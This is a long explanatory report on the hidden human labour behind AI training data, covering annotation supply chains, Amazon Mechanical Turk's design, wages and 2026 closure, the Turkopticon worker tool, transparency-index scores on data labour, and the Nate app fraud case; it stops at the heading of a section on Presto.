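# Why annotation workers are hard to see, and why AI governance has largely left them out

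## What annotation workers do and who can see them

In annotation, people label, sort, write, rate or correct data that developers use to train or test AI systems. Annotation workers draw outlines around pedestrians in street photographs, type out recorded speech, mark comments as angry or sarcastic, and pick the better of two chatbot answers. Some work at home through a website that pays them by the task. Others are employees of outsourcing firms, often in countries such as Kenya, India or the Philippines. Researchers and worker groups also use a wider term, "data worker", which includes content moderators, who review posts for social media companies. Technology firms are the best-known customers, but The Conversation's *An AI job boom?* (2026) also names banks, insurers, health care, and government agencies, including defence agencies.

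Developers need annotation because most machine learning depends on examples. To build a program that recognises dogs, they need a large set of pictures that someone has already tagged "dog" or "other". The program's users seldom learn who tagged the pictures, and the people who write rules for AI have rarely tried to find out.

### One order, from the developer to the training run

*Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer from the British campaign group Privacy International, divides the training of a chatbot into stages. The developer first trains a model on a huge amount of unlabelled text, then on examples that people have labelled, and then on people's rankings of the model's own answers. Suppose a company at the ranking stage wants its chatbot to give clearer answers. It has the model write two answers to each of, say, 20,000 questions, drafts guidelines on what makes one answer better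 than another, and sends everything to a vendor, a company that sells annotation.

The vendor divides the order into tasks that take a few minutes each. A task might consist of one question, two answers, a scale to click and perhaps a box for reasons. The vendor can offer the tasks on a digital labour platform, where workers who qualify compete to claim them, or pass them to an outsourcing firm, whose staff find them in a queue on an office computer.

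The worker who opens the task may not know whose chatbot it is. Privacy International, drawing on a 2023 investigation by The Verge, describes Kenyan annotators whose projects had names like "Crab Generation" and "Pillbox Bratwurst". They did not know that Remotasks, the platform they used, belonged to the annotation company Scale AI. The worker reads both answers, looks up a fact if the time limit allows, chooses one and submits her choice. A reviewer, or a program that compares her choice with other people's, then accepts or rejects her work. On many platforms, rejected work is unpaid.

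The vendor sends the ratings back to the developer as a table, in which one worker's afternoon of ratings fills a few dozen rows. In the usual method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses the table to train a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well with that second model. Neither step requires the worker's name, hourly pay or employer, so the developer can complete both without learning any of them.

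Real supply chains, the series of contracts between developer and worker, are often longer than this. Microsoft runs a task system called UHRS, but workers cannot sign up with Microsoft directly. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) describes how they join through vendors such as Clickworker, Appen or OneForma, which handle registration, pay and support. One Egyptian worker told the researchers that Clickworker held the money from UHRS for 39 days, then sent it to PayPal, and that it reached a card at the start of the next month. A developer may also use several such chains at once. Silva's study for the Dutch research group SOMO, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, counted at least 30 intermediaries serving Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, of which Amazon alone appeared to use 18. Silva used only public sources, so the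 true number is probably higher.

### Preparing, verifying, impersonating

Rating chatbot answers is one kind of annotation. *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) groups the tasks by what they do for an AI system. It draws on interviews with workers and companies in France and 908 responses to a questionnaire on a French platform.

In the preparation stage, before the system works, workers generate new data or annotate existing data. To generate data, they might record five ways to ask a voice assistant about the weather. One annotation task had people circle the tomatoes in photographs of salads. A teacher who did it guessed that it was for a nutrition app. A younger, unemployed worker thought everyone knew what a tomato was and could make no sense of the task.

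Verification comes after the system is running. A transcriber whom the researchers call J. spent six months listening to recordings of people talking to a virtual assistant and correcting the assistant's transcriptions. Most recordings were 3 to 15 seconds long, and the users did not know she was listening to them.

In impersonation, a person does what the customer believes a machine is doing. The French start-up behind Julie Desk, an email assistant that arranges meetings, had no algorithm for its first eight months, so its own staff answered every request by hand. Companies often do this to save money. At the time of the study, marking every pixel of an image cost a few dollars, while a simple category label cost a cent or two, so a start-up could find it cheaper to pay people to do the job than to pay for the data, hardware and engineers needed to automate it.

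The categories overlap, as Tubaro and colleagues acknowledge. In the chatbot ratings above, for example, the worker verifies a trained model's output, and her rating is used to prepare the next version. More broadly, they argued that AI production would go on needing such work, because machine learning needs ever more data and people would always have to check the finished systems' output. The evidence since then mostly supports them, though the workers have changed. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) reports that human annotators still hold the dominant share of the market, and that 84% of the 914 American annotators surveyed had at least a bachelor's degree.

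### Contractors and employees

*Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019) describes two women who do nearly the same job. Joan, in Houston, takes tasks from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork marketplace, and earns about $40 in a ten-hour day. Kala, in Bangalore, sorts words and images on Microsoft's UHRS, but she gets the work through an outsourcing company.

Different laws apply to annotation workers depending on whether they work through a platform or an outsourcing firm. A platform typically treats its workers as independent contractors and pays them for each task the client accepts. An outsourcing firm typically has employees, who can usually claim a minimum wage, paid leave and some protection against dismissal, and who know which company to sue. A contractor can claim most of these rights only by showing that she has been misclassified, meaning that the company calls her self-employed although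 the facts of her work show that she is an employee.

Miceli, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2024), in *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?*, found non-disclosure agreements everywhere in outsourcing firms but rarely among the participants they had recruited through platforms. So employees, who have a better legal claim than platform workers, are often not allowed to describe their jobs to outsiders.

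The two groups are harder to separate in practice than in law. Kala works from her bedroom and often cannot find more than 15 hours of tasks a week, which sounds more like platform work than a job. Silva classes Appen as an outsourcing firm, while GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German development agency, classes it as a platform.

In both arrangements, the client can change the terms of work without employing the workers. In 2023, American workers training Google's AI model through Appen won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. The following year Google ended the contract, saying it wanted more efficiency. The contract had brought in roughly 30% of Appen's revenue. Appen cut at least 100 direct employees, but Silva could not establish how many contractors lost work.

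### Ghost work, and what exactly is hidden

Sociologists use "invisible labour" for work that other people rely on but either do not see or do not count as work; housework is the standard example. Gray and Suri coined "ghost work" for the invisible labour behind apps, websites and AI systems, which is hard to see and, in their words, "often intentionally hidden". They think on-demand work becomes ghost work when the law leaves it undefined and companies hide it from the consumers who benefit, not that such work is bad in itself.

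The book's main example is an Uber ride in Chicago. The driver has shaved off his beard, so his selfie no longer matches his photo on file, and Uber's software suspends his account. A woman in Hyderabad, working through the platform CrowdFlower, has a limited time to compare the two pictures. She clicks "okay", and the passenger gets in. By the book's estimate, such checks happened about 13,000 times a day in the United States. Uber knew about them because it paid for them, but the passengers and drivers did not.

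Labour is therefore always invisible *to somebody*, and *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* (Williams and Miceli, 2023) examines how and to whom. It also helps to specify what is hidden.

People may not know that humans are involved at all. Impersonation depends on their not knowing, and verification often does too. When newspapers reported in 2019 that workers listened to conversations with smart assistants, the public was outraged because customers had assumed that only machines processed their conversations.

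Workers can also remain unidentified when their involvement is common knowledge. Everyone in the industry knows that people rate chatbot answers, yet in 2025, according to Silva, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to say which annotation services they had used for their models. Without the vendor's name, a journalist or labour inspector has nowhere to start looking for the workers. Sometimes secrecy also prevents the workers from naming the client.

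Working conditions can stay hidden even when the annotation vendor is known. Amazon's cloud marketplace recommends vendors by name, and Amazon screens them for cybersecurity and for whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements, but Silva found no sign that it checks pay or safety. Outside researchers had systematically assessed working conditions at four of the 30 intermediaries she studied, and all four scored below 5 out of 10.

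Disclosing one of these things does not reveal the others. A company can advertise its "humans in the loop" and say nothing about who they are. Making workers fully visible does not by itself raise their wages, and Williams and Miceli warn against treating visibility as the goal.

### How many people do this work

Nobody knows how many annotation workers there are. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* provides the most commonly cited figure, 154 to 435 million, but that estimate covers everyone who does online gig work, including freelance designers and programmers.

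The researchers used different methods for the two ends of the range. For the low end, they used web traffic to gig platforms to estimate that there were 154 million registered workers, of whom about 60 million were active. For the high end, they ran an online survey in 17 countries in the summer of 2022. It asked whether people had, in the past twelve months, done short online tasks or jobs that they found through a website or app and for which a platform coordinated the payment. The researchers multiplied each country's share of "yes" answers by its number of internet users, then used web traffic to scale the results up to whole regions, which gave 412.5 million. They added about 22 million from an older study for North America, which they had not surveyed.

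A programmer in Lagos with one freelance contract would have answered yes, while someone employed to label images all day in a Nairobi office could truthfully have answered no. The range therefore includes far more than annotation work, and it can also leave out annotators who are employees.

The top figure looks high even as a count of gig workers. The World Bank team acknowledges that the countries it sampled had more gig workers than their neighbours, which may push the total up. The team also compared its results with estimates based on Vietnam's official labour force survey. Its figures for people who live mainly from gig work were reasonably close to those estimates, but its figures for all gig workers were more than four times as high.

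Other writers have since strayed further from what the number measures. In *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide*, Dragstra (2026) gives it as the number of platform workers, a group that includes the delivery riders and drivers whom the survey question excluded. Miceli and colleagues apply the corresponding share of the world's labour force, 4.4 to 12.5%, to microworkers, who do very small online tasks. One of them, Casilli, had correctly noted a year earlier, in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* (2023), that the figure covers freelancing as well as micro-tasks.

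Oxford Economics estimates that about 200,000 people in the United States earned money from annotation in 2024, in addition to 9,000 full-time jobs. The estimate covers annotation specifically, but the consultancy modelled it from Scale AI's own data and a market-size estimate ranging from $2.7 billion to $5.0 billion, and everyone in the accompanying survey worked on Scale AI's platform Outlier. Worldwide, no one can responsibly be much more precise than "millions", the word GIZ uses.

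The platforms' own figures don't reliably show how many people do this work. Some platforms claim tens of millions of workers each, which Miceli and colleagues consider inflated, and many people have accounts on several platforms, so adding up accounts counts them more than once. High turnover and trade secrets make it hard to estimate even how fast this work is growing in Europe. Raymond and colleagues want national censuses and other official statistics to measure data work. Without those measurements, a government considering a rule for annotation workers cannot say how many people it would cover.

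### What AI law and labour law regulate

AI law usually regulates products and protects the people they affect, such as patients, chatbot users and job applicants whom a hiring system screens out. A typical rule requires the company that develops a system and the organisation that uses it to test it, document it, watch for errors or tell people that they are dealing with a machine. A worker who labelled CVs for the hiring system is not covered unless the law also addresses how the system is produced. GIZ makes a similar criticism of policy debates, which it says often focus on downstream effects such as bias and transparency and neglect how companies produce AI systems.

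Labour law usually requires employers to follow rules on their employees' wages, hours, safety and dismissal. Platform contractors have no employer on paper, and Gray and Suri argue that no employment law fits people who are independent of any single employer but depend on a platform. According to Raymond and colleagues, Egypt's 2025 labour law keeps the traditional definitions, which leave platform workers without a guaranteed minimum wage, and does not address Egyptians who work for foreign platforms. The news agency AFP (2025) reported that Kenya, a centre of the industry, has no law on annotation work. Employees of outsourcing firms have more legal protection, but normally only against the firm itself. The client that set the price and the deadline is a separate company, often in another country. When workers have gone to court, Google and Meta have denied being their employer and said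 the vendor was.

Efforts to close this gap could start by widening labour law's definition of an employer or by including annotation workers in AI rules. So far, AI rules have tended to leave these workers out, which they can do in three ways.

Tubaro and colleagues remarked in 2020 that even laudable attempts to write ethical principles for AI did not explicitly consider micro-work.

A rule can also treat annotation only as a matter of data quality. For example, it might require developers to record how they labelled their training data and to check the labels for bias. A developer who paid annotators a dollar an hour could fully comply, as long as the labels were good. The rule might help workers indirectly, if developers concluded that tired and hurried people make mistakes, but it would give workers no rights they could enforce.

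A text can also mention the workers, even warmly, without imposing a duty on anyone. Government strategies tend to do this because they treat annotation as a source of employment. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates companies on their working conditions, quotes Kenya's AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 as saying that "AI-driven jobs" can address unemployment, especially among the young. Taken alone, that statement presents the jobs as a benefit and leaves pay, hours and contracts to whoever is hiring.

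## Amazon Mechanical Turk: how a platform's design hides its workers

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in late 2005 as a website where businesses could pay people small sums for tasks that computers did badly. The name comes from an eighteenth-century machine that seemed to play chess by itself but had a human player inside. Krista Pawloski, who began working on the platform in 2008, recalls in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race* (2026) that Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, called the service "artificial artificial intelligence". A customer's software could send a question as if to an AI system, and a person would answer it.

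The joke works only if customers know that people do the work, and Amazon advertised that they did. But customers still learned almost nothing about who the workers were or how much they earned per hour, in large part because of how Amazon built the marketplace.

### What the client saw

According to Irani and Silberman's *Turkopticon* (2013), Bezos presented the service to an audience at MIT in 2006 as "human-as-a-service", a play on "software as a service", the term for software that companies rent over the internet. Amazon sold it alongside rented storage and computing power. Clients could fill in web forms or use an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that lets one program send requests to another. With the API, a client's software could send requests to people much as it did to a database.

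Suppose a laboratory wanted to know which of 10,000 photographs showed a dog. A programmer would make a web form with a picture and two buttons, write instructions, set a price of, say, two cents, and choose who could take the task. She could filter workers by country, qualification test results, or approval rating, which was the share of a worker's past tasks that clients had accepted. Her program would then post the tasks, and could put thousands of people to work in an afternoon. It would get back a table listing each picture's file name, the answer, the times at which the worker accepted and submitted the task, and an ID made of letters and digits in place of the worker's name. She would use another command to pay for the answer or refuse it.

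Workers often knew just as little about their clients, because many clients used pseudonyms. For one job, Pawloski said "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times, and she inferred that Google was paying for the work.

Clients paid by the task, so the results table had no column for an hourly wage. A client could estimate one from the times in the table, but these covered only the minutes between accepting a task and submitting it. The results left out the time workers spent looking for tasks or working on tasks they gave up halfway, and clients did not pay for that time.

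The client also had 30 days to decide whether to pay. Clients owed nothing for an answer they rejected and could still use it, because Amazon's terms gave them the intellectual property in everything workers submitted. Many clients left the decision to software. They mixed in questions whose answers they already knew, or sent the same picture to several people and threw out any answer that disagreed with the majority. A worker who was right when the others were wrong could therefore lose her pay. She could write to the client, who did not have to reply. Dahn Tamir, a large client, told Irani that the time it took to look at an email cost more than the work had. If enough workers complained, the head of one crowdsourcing start-up had his team check whether its program was judging answers badly, but the team rarely went back and paid the people who had complained.

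Rejection could do more damage to a worker's approval rating than to her earnings. A newcomer with 495 approvals out of 500 tasks has a rating of 99%. If one client then rejects another 80 of her tasks, her rating drops to 85%, and she loses access to every task that requires 95%. To get back to 95%, she needs 1,120 approvals in a row, all from tasks still open to workers with poor ratings. The same 80 rejections would barely change the rating of a worker with 100,000 approved tasks.

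Amazon's terms classed everyone on the platform as an independent contractor, though a court might have disagreed. In a 1985 case, *Donovan v. DialAmerica*, judges held that people who looked up telephone numbers at home, for a fee per number, were employees with a right to the minimum wage. When Irani and Silberman wrote, nobody had tested Amazon's terms in court. In a later history of her project, *Turkopticon: From Software to Worker Organizing* (2025), Irani points out that Mechanical Turk workers also had a more complicated case than Uber drivers because they worked for so many different clients. Contractor status also made it risky for workers to bargain together, because American antitrust law treats contractors as separate companies. If they agree on a rate among themselves, a client can accuse them of price fixing.

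Workers had to find one another outside the platform. They gathered on Reddit, in Facebook groups and on independent forums, where they passed on well-paid tasks and shared scripts that sped up the work. Sherry Stanley, who lived in rural West Virginia without a car, compared her Facebook group to an office crew. But these forums were not always a safe place to talk about organising. Workers disagreed fiercely about what they could fairly expect from clients, and called the resulting rows "mega-drama".

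### Why researchers liked it: the case of ImageNet

Machine learning researchers in the late 2000s needed far more labelled examples than their students could produce. ImageNet, a collection of pictures sorted by what they show, is the best-known case. Fei-Fei Li's team took nouns from WordNet, a dictionary database, and downloaded candidate pictures for each from search engines. Many of the pictures were wrong, so the team hired Mechanical Turk workers to check them. Workers saw a definition, for instance of "Burmese cat", with a batch of pictures, and marked the ones that matched. Several people judged each picture, and the team kept it only if a clear majority said yes. Harder categories needed more votes, because fewer people can recognise a Burmese cat than a cat in general.

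By Li's count, nearly 50,000 people in 167 countries helped produce a collection of about 15 million pictures in 22,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network trained on part of the collection won an annual image recognition contest by such a wide margin that much of the field switched to its method.

Because of the voting, anonymity caused the researchers few problems. They did not need to know whether a particular worker was careful, because other workers would outvote her mistakes. They also did not have to hire 50,000 people, which no university laboratory could have done. Amazon understood the appeal. On its website, it listed machine learning first among the platform's uses and promised that payment by task would "significantly lower costs".

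Irani and Silberman also argue that the web forms and the API let clients think of themselves as builders of new technology, though they were also employers. This interpretation rests on only four formal interviews with clients and many informal conversations, but it fits well with Tamir's remark about email.

### Turkopticon

In 2008 Lilly Irani and Six Silberman posted a task on Mechanical Turk that asked workers to write a "bill of rights". Of the 67 people who answered, 35 complained of unfair or arbitrary rejections, 26 wanted faster payment, 14 asked for fair pay in general, and only 7 mentioned a minimum wage or a minimum payment per task. Clients could screen workers by their approval ratings, but workers had no similar score for clients, so Irani and Silberman built one.

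Turkopticon was an extension for Firefox and Chrome that added a button beside each client's name in Amazon's list of tasks. Workers could hover over the button to see the average ratings other workers had given the client for answering messages, paying well for the time a task took, judging work fairly and paying promptly. Reviewers also had to write a comment, which helped readers decide whether to believe them. The site masked part of each reviewer's email address to guard against retaliation. Experienced workers moderated the reviews because some clients wrote glowing reviews of themselves. The first 300 reviews came from a paid task on Mechanical Turk. Dolores Labs, a crowdsourcing company, funded the task because it thought a fairer market would be good for the industry.

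The name Turkopticon refers to the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching. Irani and Silberman hoped that clients would behave better if they knew workers might be reviewing them.

At Turkopticon's peak, Irani reports, 20,000 people a month were writing reviews, and the database eventually held more than half a million. Its makers had hoped that Amazon would build protections for workers into the platform, but in 2013 they reported that it had not. They also worried that their tool helped to legitimise a bad marketplace by making it easier to live with. One smaller problem was that two dollars an hour might earn a client a good rating for generosity from a worker in India and a terrible one from an American.

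*From critical design to critical infrastructure*, an article about Turkopticon, says the tool "was never meant to be a solution" and calls crowdsourcing a case where design cannot solve the problem. Amazon knew about the tool. It bought the domain name turkopticon.com in 2009, according to an interview that the German union IG Metall published. Looking back in 2025, Irani said more bluntly than she had in 2013 that Amazon had in effect left the care of its workers to volunteers, who were burning out.

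From 2019 she and Silberman handed the project over to workers, who turned it into an advocacy group. The group helped more than 1,000 people reverse mistaken account suspensions. Its main campaign, against mass rejections, failed. The organisers accepted that clients should be able to refuse bad work, and asked Amazon only to limit how many rejections from one batch could count against a worker's rating. They suggested ten a day. A few thousand people signed their petition.

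In 2022 a client called AI Insights rejected the work on all 70,000 of its one-cent tasks. Many workers lost a total of $700 between them, and the rejections also counted against their ratings. According to the organisers, Amazon's representatives admitted that the client had made a coding error and rejected the work unfairly, but Amazon still refused to compensate the workers. The organisers also brought a worker to a meeting with Amazon so that the managers would have a real person in front of them. A mass rejection had pushed her rating too low for her to go on working. The managers agreed that her rejections were unfair but said they could not remove them from her record.

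### What an hour of work paid

Most early estimates of pay on Mechanical Turk came from asking workers. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) instead used logs from a browser extension that 2,676 workers had installed to see what tasks paid per hour. Between September 2014 and January 2017, the extension recorded 3.8 million tasks, with the price of each one and the times at which the worker accepted it and then submitted it or gave up.

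Calculating an hourly wage requires deciding what counts as working time. The simplest method adds up the minutes between accepting and finishing each task. This overcounts when a worker accepts five tasks at once to stop others from taking them, because the same minutes count toward several tasks, and it leaves out the time she spends looking for the next task. So the team also tried merging overlapping tasks into one stretch of work, and then merging tasks less than a minute apart as well. The median worker earned $1.77 an hour by the simplest method, $2.11 with the overlaps merged, and $1.99 with the short gaps added. Only about 4% of workers averaged more than $7.25, the federal minimum wage.

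The average client paid $11.58 an hour, but workers earned far less because the clients who paid badly posted far more tasks. Still, 4,473 clients paid more than the minimum wage. Workers could gain a good deal by identifying them, and Turkopticon's reviews could help.

Rejection is the workers' chief complaint, but clients rejected only 0.6% of tasks with a known outcome. Tasks that workers started and then abandoned took up almost a third of all the hours in the log. The log does not record why, but some forms may have been broken, and some workers may have quit because they feared rejection.

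The "almost a third" figure is less certain than it seems. Hara and colleagues discarded the longest and shortest 5% of submitted tasks, partly because workers sometimes forget a task and leave it open, but their totals imply that they kept every task that workers gave up. Half of those tasks lasted less than 30 seconds, yet the mean was over six minutes, so a fairly small number of forgotten tasks could account for many of the hours. Even without the unpaid tasks, the median task paid only $3.31 an hour, so the finding of low wages does not depend on those hours. Hara and colleagues worry more about who was in the sample, since experienced workers may have had little interest in the extension, and workers who automated parts of a task may have earned more.

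For *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work*, Toxtli, Suri and Savage (2021) built an extension that followed 100 Mechanical Turk workers through 40,903 tasks. It recorded the unpaid time they spent on activities such as finding good tasks, messaging clients and managing payments. The median wage was $3.76 an hour excluding this time and $2.83 including it. Managing payments took the longest, followed by what Toxtli and colleagues call hyper-vigilance, which meant watching clients' profiles for new work or constantly searching for it.

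A fall from $3.76 to $2.83 corresponds to roughly 20 unpaid minutes for every paid hour. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to documenting annotation, cites a similar figure of 18 minutes from an earlier report. The wages here are higher than Hara's, but the two teams studied different workers and counted time differently, so the difference doesn't show that pay rose.

### From ten cents to an hourly wage

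Suppose a task pays ten cents and takes one minute. A client who looks at those two numbers sees a wage of $6 an hour.

A worker might submit 120 such tasks in two hours and have six rejected by the client. She also spends 40 minutes looking for work, an estimate based on Toxtli and colleagues' figures, and 20 minutes on tasks she abandons. Her actual hourly wage is the money she receives divided by all three hours.

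| What the calculation includes | Pay | Time | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 submitted tasks | $12.00 | 2 h | $6.00 |
| Less six rejected tasks | $11.40 | 2 h | $5.70 |
| Plus time spent looking for work | $11.40 | 2 h 40 min | $4.28 |
| Plus time on tasks she gave up | $11.40 | 3 h | $3.80 |

Her rejection rate, six in 120, is about eight times the rate in Hara's data, but rejections cost her only 30 cents an hour. The unpaid hour costs her $1.90. The client's records show the rejections but not the unpaid hour.

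### Flexibility, and the problem of waiting time

Irani and Silberman began as critics of the platform, and some of the workers they met did not share their view. For every person who needed the money for rent or groceries, they found another who worked for fun or to kill time. Others needed work they could do at home, at hours they chose. Pawloski started during maternity leave. Krystal Kauffman, later Turkopticon's lead organiser, started in 2015, when remote jobs were much rarer, because illness kept her at home. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026), she agrees that the platform offered flexibility but rejects the idea that people like her were simply choosing low pay, writing that she had "no meaningful choice".

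Flexible work also makes any wage estimate easier to dispute. When a worker spends half an hour refreshing the task list while cooking dinner, it is unclear how much of that time is work. Counting all of it sharply lowers her hourly wage, while counting none of it may make the wage look respectable. Hara and colleagues counted gaps between tasks only when they were shorter than a minute, so their figures leave out a ten-minute search for work and overstate the wage. They understate it when a worker leaves a task open during dinner, because that time counts as work.

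I would not put much weight on the difference between $2 and $3 an hour, then.

But both studies put the median wage below $4 an hour, little more than half the American minimum wage, however they count the time. *CrowdWorkSheets* also points out that the unpaid effort of finding tasks conflicts with the flexibility that draws many people to crowdwork, since workers who want the good tasks have to be at their screens when those tasks appear.

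### The closure in 2026

These wages are from an earlier period. By 2024, Irani writes, Mechanical Turk was no longer the main place where people labelled data for AI. Pawloski names Outlier, Appen, Mercor, Telus and Prolific among the competitors that had taken over the business.

Wheatley's *Amazon's Mechanical Turk service now on life support* (2026), published on the news site SiliconANGLE in early July 2026, reported that Amazon was about to stop accepting new users. Amazon said at the time that existing customers could carry on as normal, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Amazon припинить приймати нових клієнтів для Mechanical Turk* (2026). Less than two months later, Amazon announced that it would close the platform, and it did so on 30 September.

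More than 500,000 workers had once signed up for Mechanical Turk. Kauffman writes that only a fraction of the workers and clients saw the banner announcing the closure, and that most of the workers she came across heard the news from one another on forums they had built themselves. Amazon's email followed on 27 August, about a month before the platform closed. US federal law generally requires large employers to give employees 60 days' notice before closing a workplace, but it does not cover contractors.

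Turkopticon has continued since Mechanical Turk closed. Its organisers had already decided in 2024 to support data workers everywhere, and many Mechanical Turk workers had accounts on other platforms by then. The organisers will have to start collecting reviews again, because the half million they collected describe clients on a website that no longer exists.

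## What AI companies tell the public and investors about human work

Amazon never hid from Mechanical Turk's customers that people did the work. A company that trains its own AI model on annotated data has more choice in what it reveals. Apart from a few new rules, such as the European Union's requirement that developers publish a summary of their training data, it has to tell the public little or nothing about who labelled the data. Its obligations to investors are stronger, because American law punishes companies that raise money with false statements.

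### Scoring developers on what they publish

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have scored large AI developers in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as GPT or Gemini, on which companies build chatbots and other products. Developers get one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfy, and each indicator describes something they could make public, such as their electricity use or their rules for users. The points reward only disclosure, so a company that published very low wages would score as well as one that published high wages.

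Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies for the third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and scored 13 of them on the main model each offered in May 2025. Seven companies wrote their own reports. For the other six, the team searched company websites, model documentation, research papers and reports to regulators, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies then had a week to object or supply more information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

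Three of the 100 indicators concern annotation workers. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* prints the scoring rules next to IBM's answers:

- For "new human-generated data sources", a developer names the five largest sources of data that people created or labelled for the model, such as an in-house team or an outside vendor.
- For "instructions for data generation", it publishes the instructions it gave to each of those sources.
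- For "data laborer practices", it states what the workers earn, every country that is home to at least 25% of them, and what protections they have.

The last of these is the most important for workers, but a vendor whose workers are spread evenly over five countries would have no country to report. The researchers also wrote a sample answer for developers that would earn the point. In it, an imaginary vendor in Kenya pays 15,000 shillings a month, or about $115.

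A developer would also earn the point by stating that it is not aware of its workers' conditions. Wan and colleagues loosened several indicators in this way, partly after talking to companies, because developers often depend on someone else for the facts. Their example is a developer that rents computers and needs the owner to tell it how much electricity they used. Such an admission is more informative than silence, but a developer that has never asked what its vendor pays workers can get the same point as one that publishes the wages.

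*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gave a developer one point for disclosing wages and another for describing, country by country, where people worked at each phase of preparing the data. The 2025 edition combines pay, location and labour protections into a single point. A developer must cover all three to earn it, unless it says it doesn't have the information, and readers can no longer tell from a zero which of the three is missing.

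| Edition | Developers scored | Average score out of 100 | Results on data labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Three indicators within a group of 12 on acquiring data; the group's average was 31% |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Average of 36% among the 11 developers that did not rule out using outside data labour |
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | All ten companies opaque |

In 2025, xAI, Mistral and Midjourney earned none of the 12 points for acquiring data, so they satisfied none of the three labour indicators. OpenAI earned one point, so it missed at least two of the three.

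Companies changed less than the overall fall from 58 to 41 suggests, because only nine indicators stayed exactly the same, the researchers made many others stricter, and they scored a different set of companies. But seven of the nine companies in both editions lost points, and some of them withdrew information they had once given. Meta, which dropped from 60 to 31, stopped disclosing its instructions to people creating data.

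Companies published a good deal of new information about data labour in 2024, but some of it was statements that they used none. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), Stability AI was the only developer that acknowledged using outside data labour and disclosed what it paid. Stability AI did not reply when the index team contacted it for the 2025 edition.

### How IBM got full marks

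IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest total in the index's history, and earned every available point for data acquisition. It received all three labour points after telling the researchers that it had acquired no new human-generated data for its model, so the questions about instructions, pay and protections did not apply.

Elsewhere in the same report, IBM lists "Scale" among the companies that license data to it. This is presumably Scale AI, which the researchers use as an example of a source of human-generated data. IBM also says it produced synthetic training examples with several existing models, including Mistral's Mixtral. Annotation workers may well have contributed to the licensed data and to those models. But IBM reported the data as licensed and synthetic, and neither category includes a question about workers' pay. IBM followed the rules, which stop covering workers once another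 company has turned their work into a product.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, such as IBM, earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they build their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand this information because they take on some of the model's risks. A bank that installs a chatbot could face legal trouble if the developer trained it on pirated books, so it has good reason to ask about the training data but much less reason to ask what the people who rated the chatbot's answers earned. Customer pressure may therefore make companies more open in general without making them more open about wages.

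### Research papers, model documents and users

Academic researchers were inconsistent in what they reported about their labellers before chatbots became a business. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger and colleagues, posted in 2019 and presented in 2020) examined whether machine learning papers in social computing reported where their human-labelled data came from. Some papers documented the labelling well and others hardly at all. Geiger and colleagues connect this to major textbooks, which often pass over how people make a labelled dataset, and to the many researchers who test their methods on a standard public dataset and so never deal with a labeller. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) extended the check to papers from a much wider range of fields.

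Developers now usually release a large model with a technical report or a "card" that summarises its tests and limits. Wan and colleagues found that these documents generally leave out even basic facts about the model, such as its size. They found nothing in the public material on xAI's Grok 3, Mistral Medium 3 and Midjourney V7 that satisfied a labour indicator. Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4.

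Users' knowledge of this work is harder to establish. Williams and Miceli wrote in a 2023 essay that the public and the mainstream media hardly ever discussed how much AI depends on people, but that observation does not measure what anyone knows. The public's outrage in 2019 over workers listening to smart-assistant recordings is weak evidence of what people know now, after several years of reporting on the subject. A useful survey would have to distinguish between knowing that people rate chatbot answers and knowing anything about who those people are or what they earn.

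### Nate: a shopping app with people behind it

In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Nate promised users that its AI would check out for them on shopping websites. Someone who wanted a pair of sneakers would press "buy" in the app, and the AI would select the size, enter the billing and delivery details and confirm the purchase.

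*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, summarises the indictment. Saniger, Nate's founder, told investors that the app could "transact online without human intervention", apart from a few unusual cases, and he raised more than $40 million partly through such claims. Prosecutors allege that the app's real automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines, whom the company called "purchasing assistants", completed the orders by hand. Combs (2025), in *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged*, reports from court documents that Nate also used contractors in Romania.

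In the autumn of 2021, before the holiday season, Saniger allegedly had his engineers build bots to handle some of the purchases, although he had repeatedly denied that Nate used them. He also allegedly restricted access to the internal dashboard that showed the automation rate and told employees that the data was a "trade secret". The news site The Information reported in 2022 that people were doing the work, according to Fortune (2025), but criminal charges came only in 2025. The allegations against Saniger are the prosecution's account, and the press release notes that he was presumed innocent.

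The contractors were doing what Tubaro and colleagues call impersonation. They appear in the press release as evidence of the deception. The release covers where they worked and what they did, but not their pay, their contracts or what became of them. Matthew Podolsky, the acting U.S. Attorney, described the harm such schemes do to investors, honest start-ups seeking funding and AI development in general, but did not mention the workers.

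### Presto: orders taken from the other side of the world

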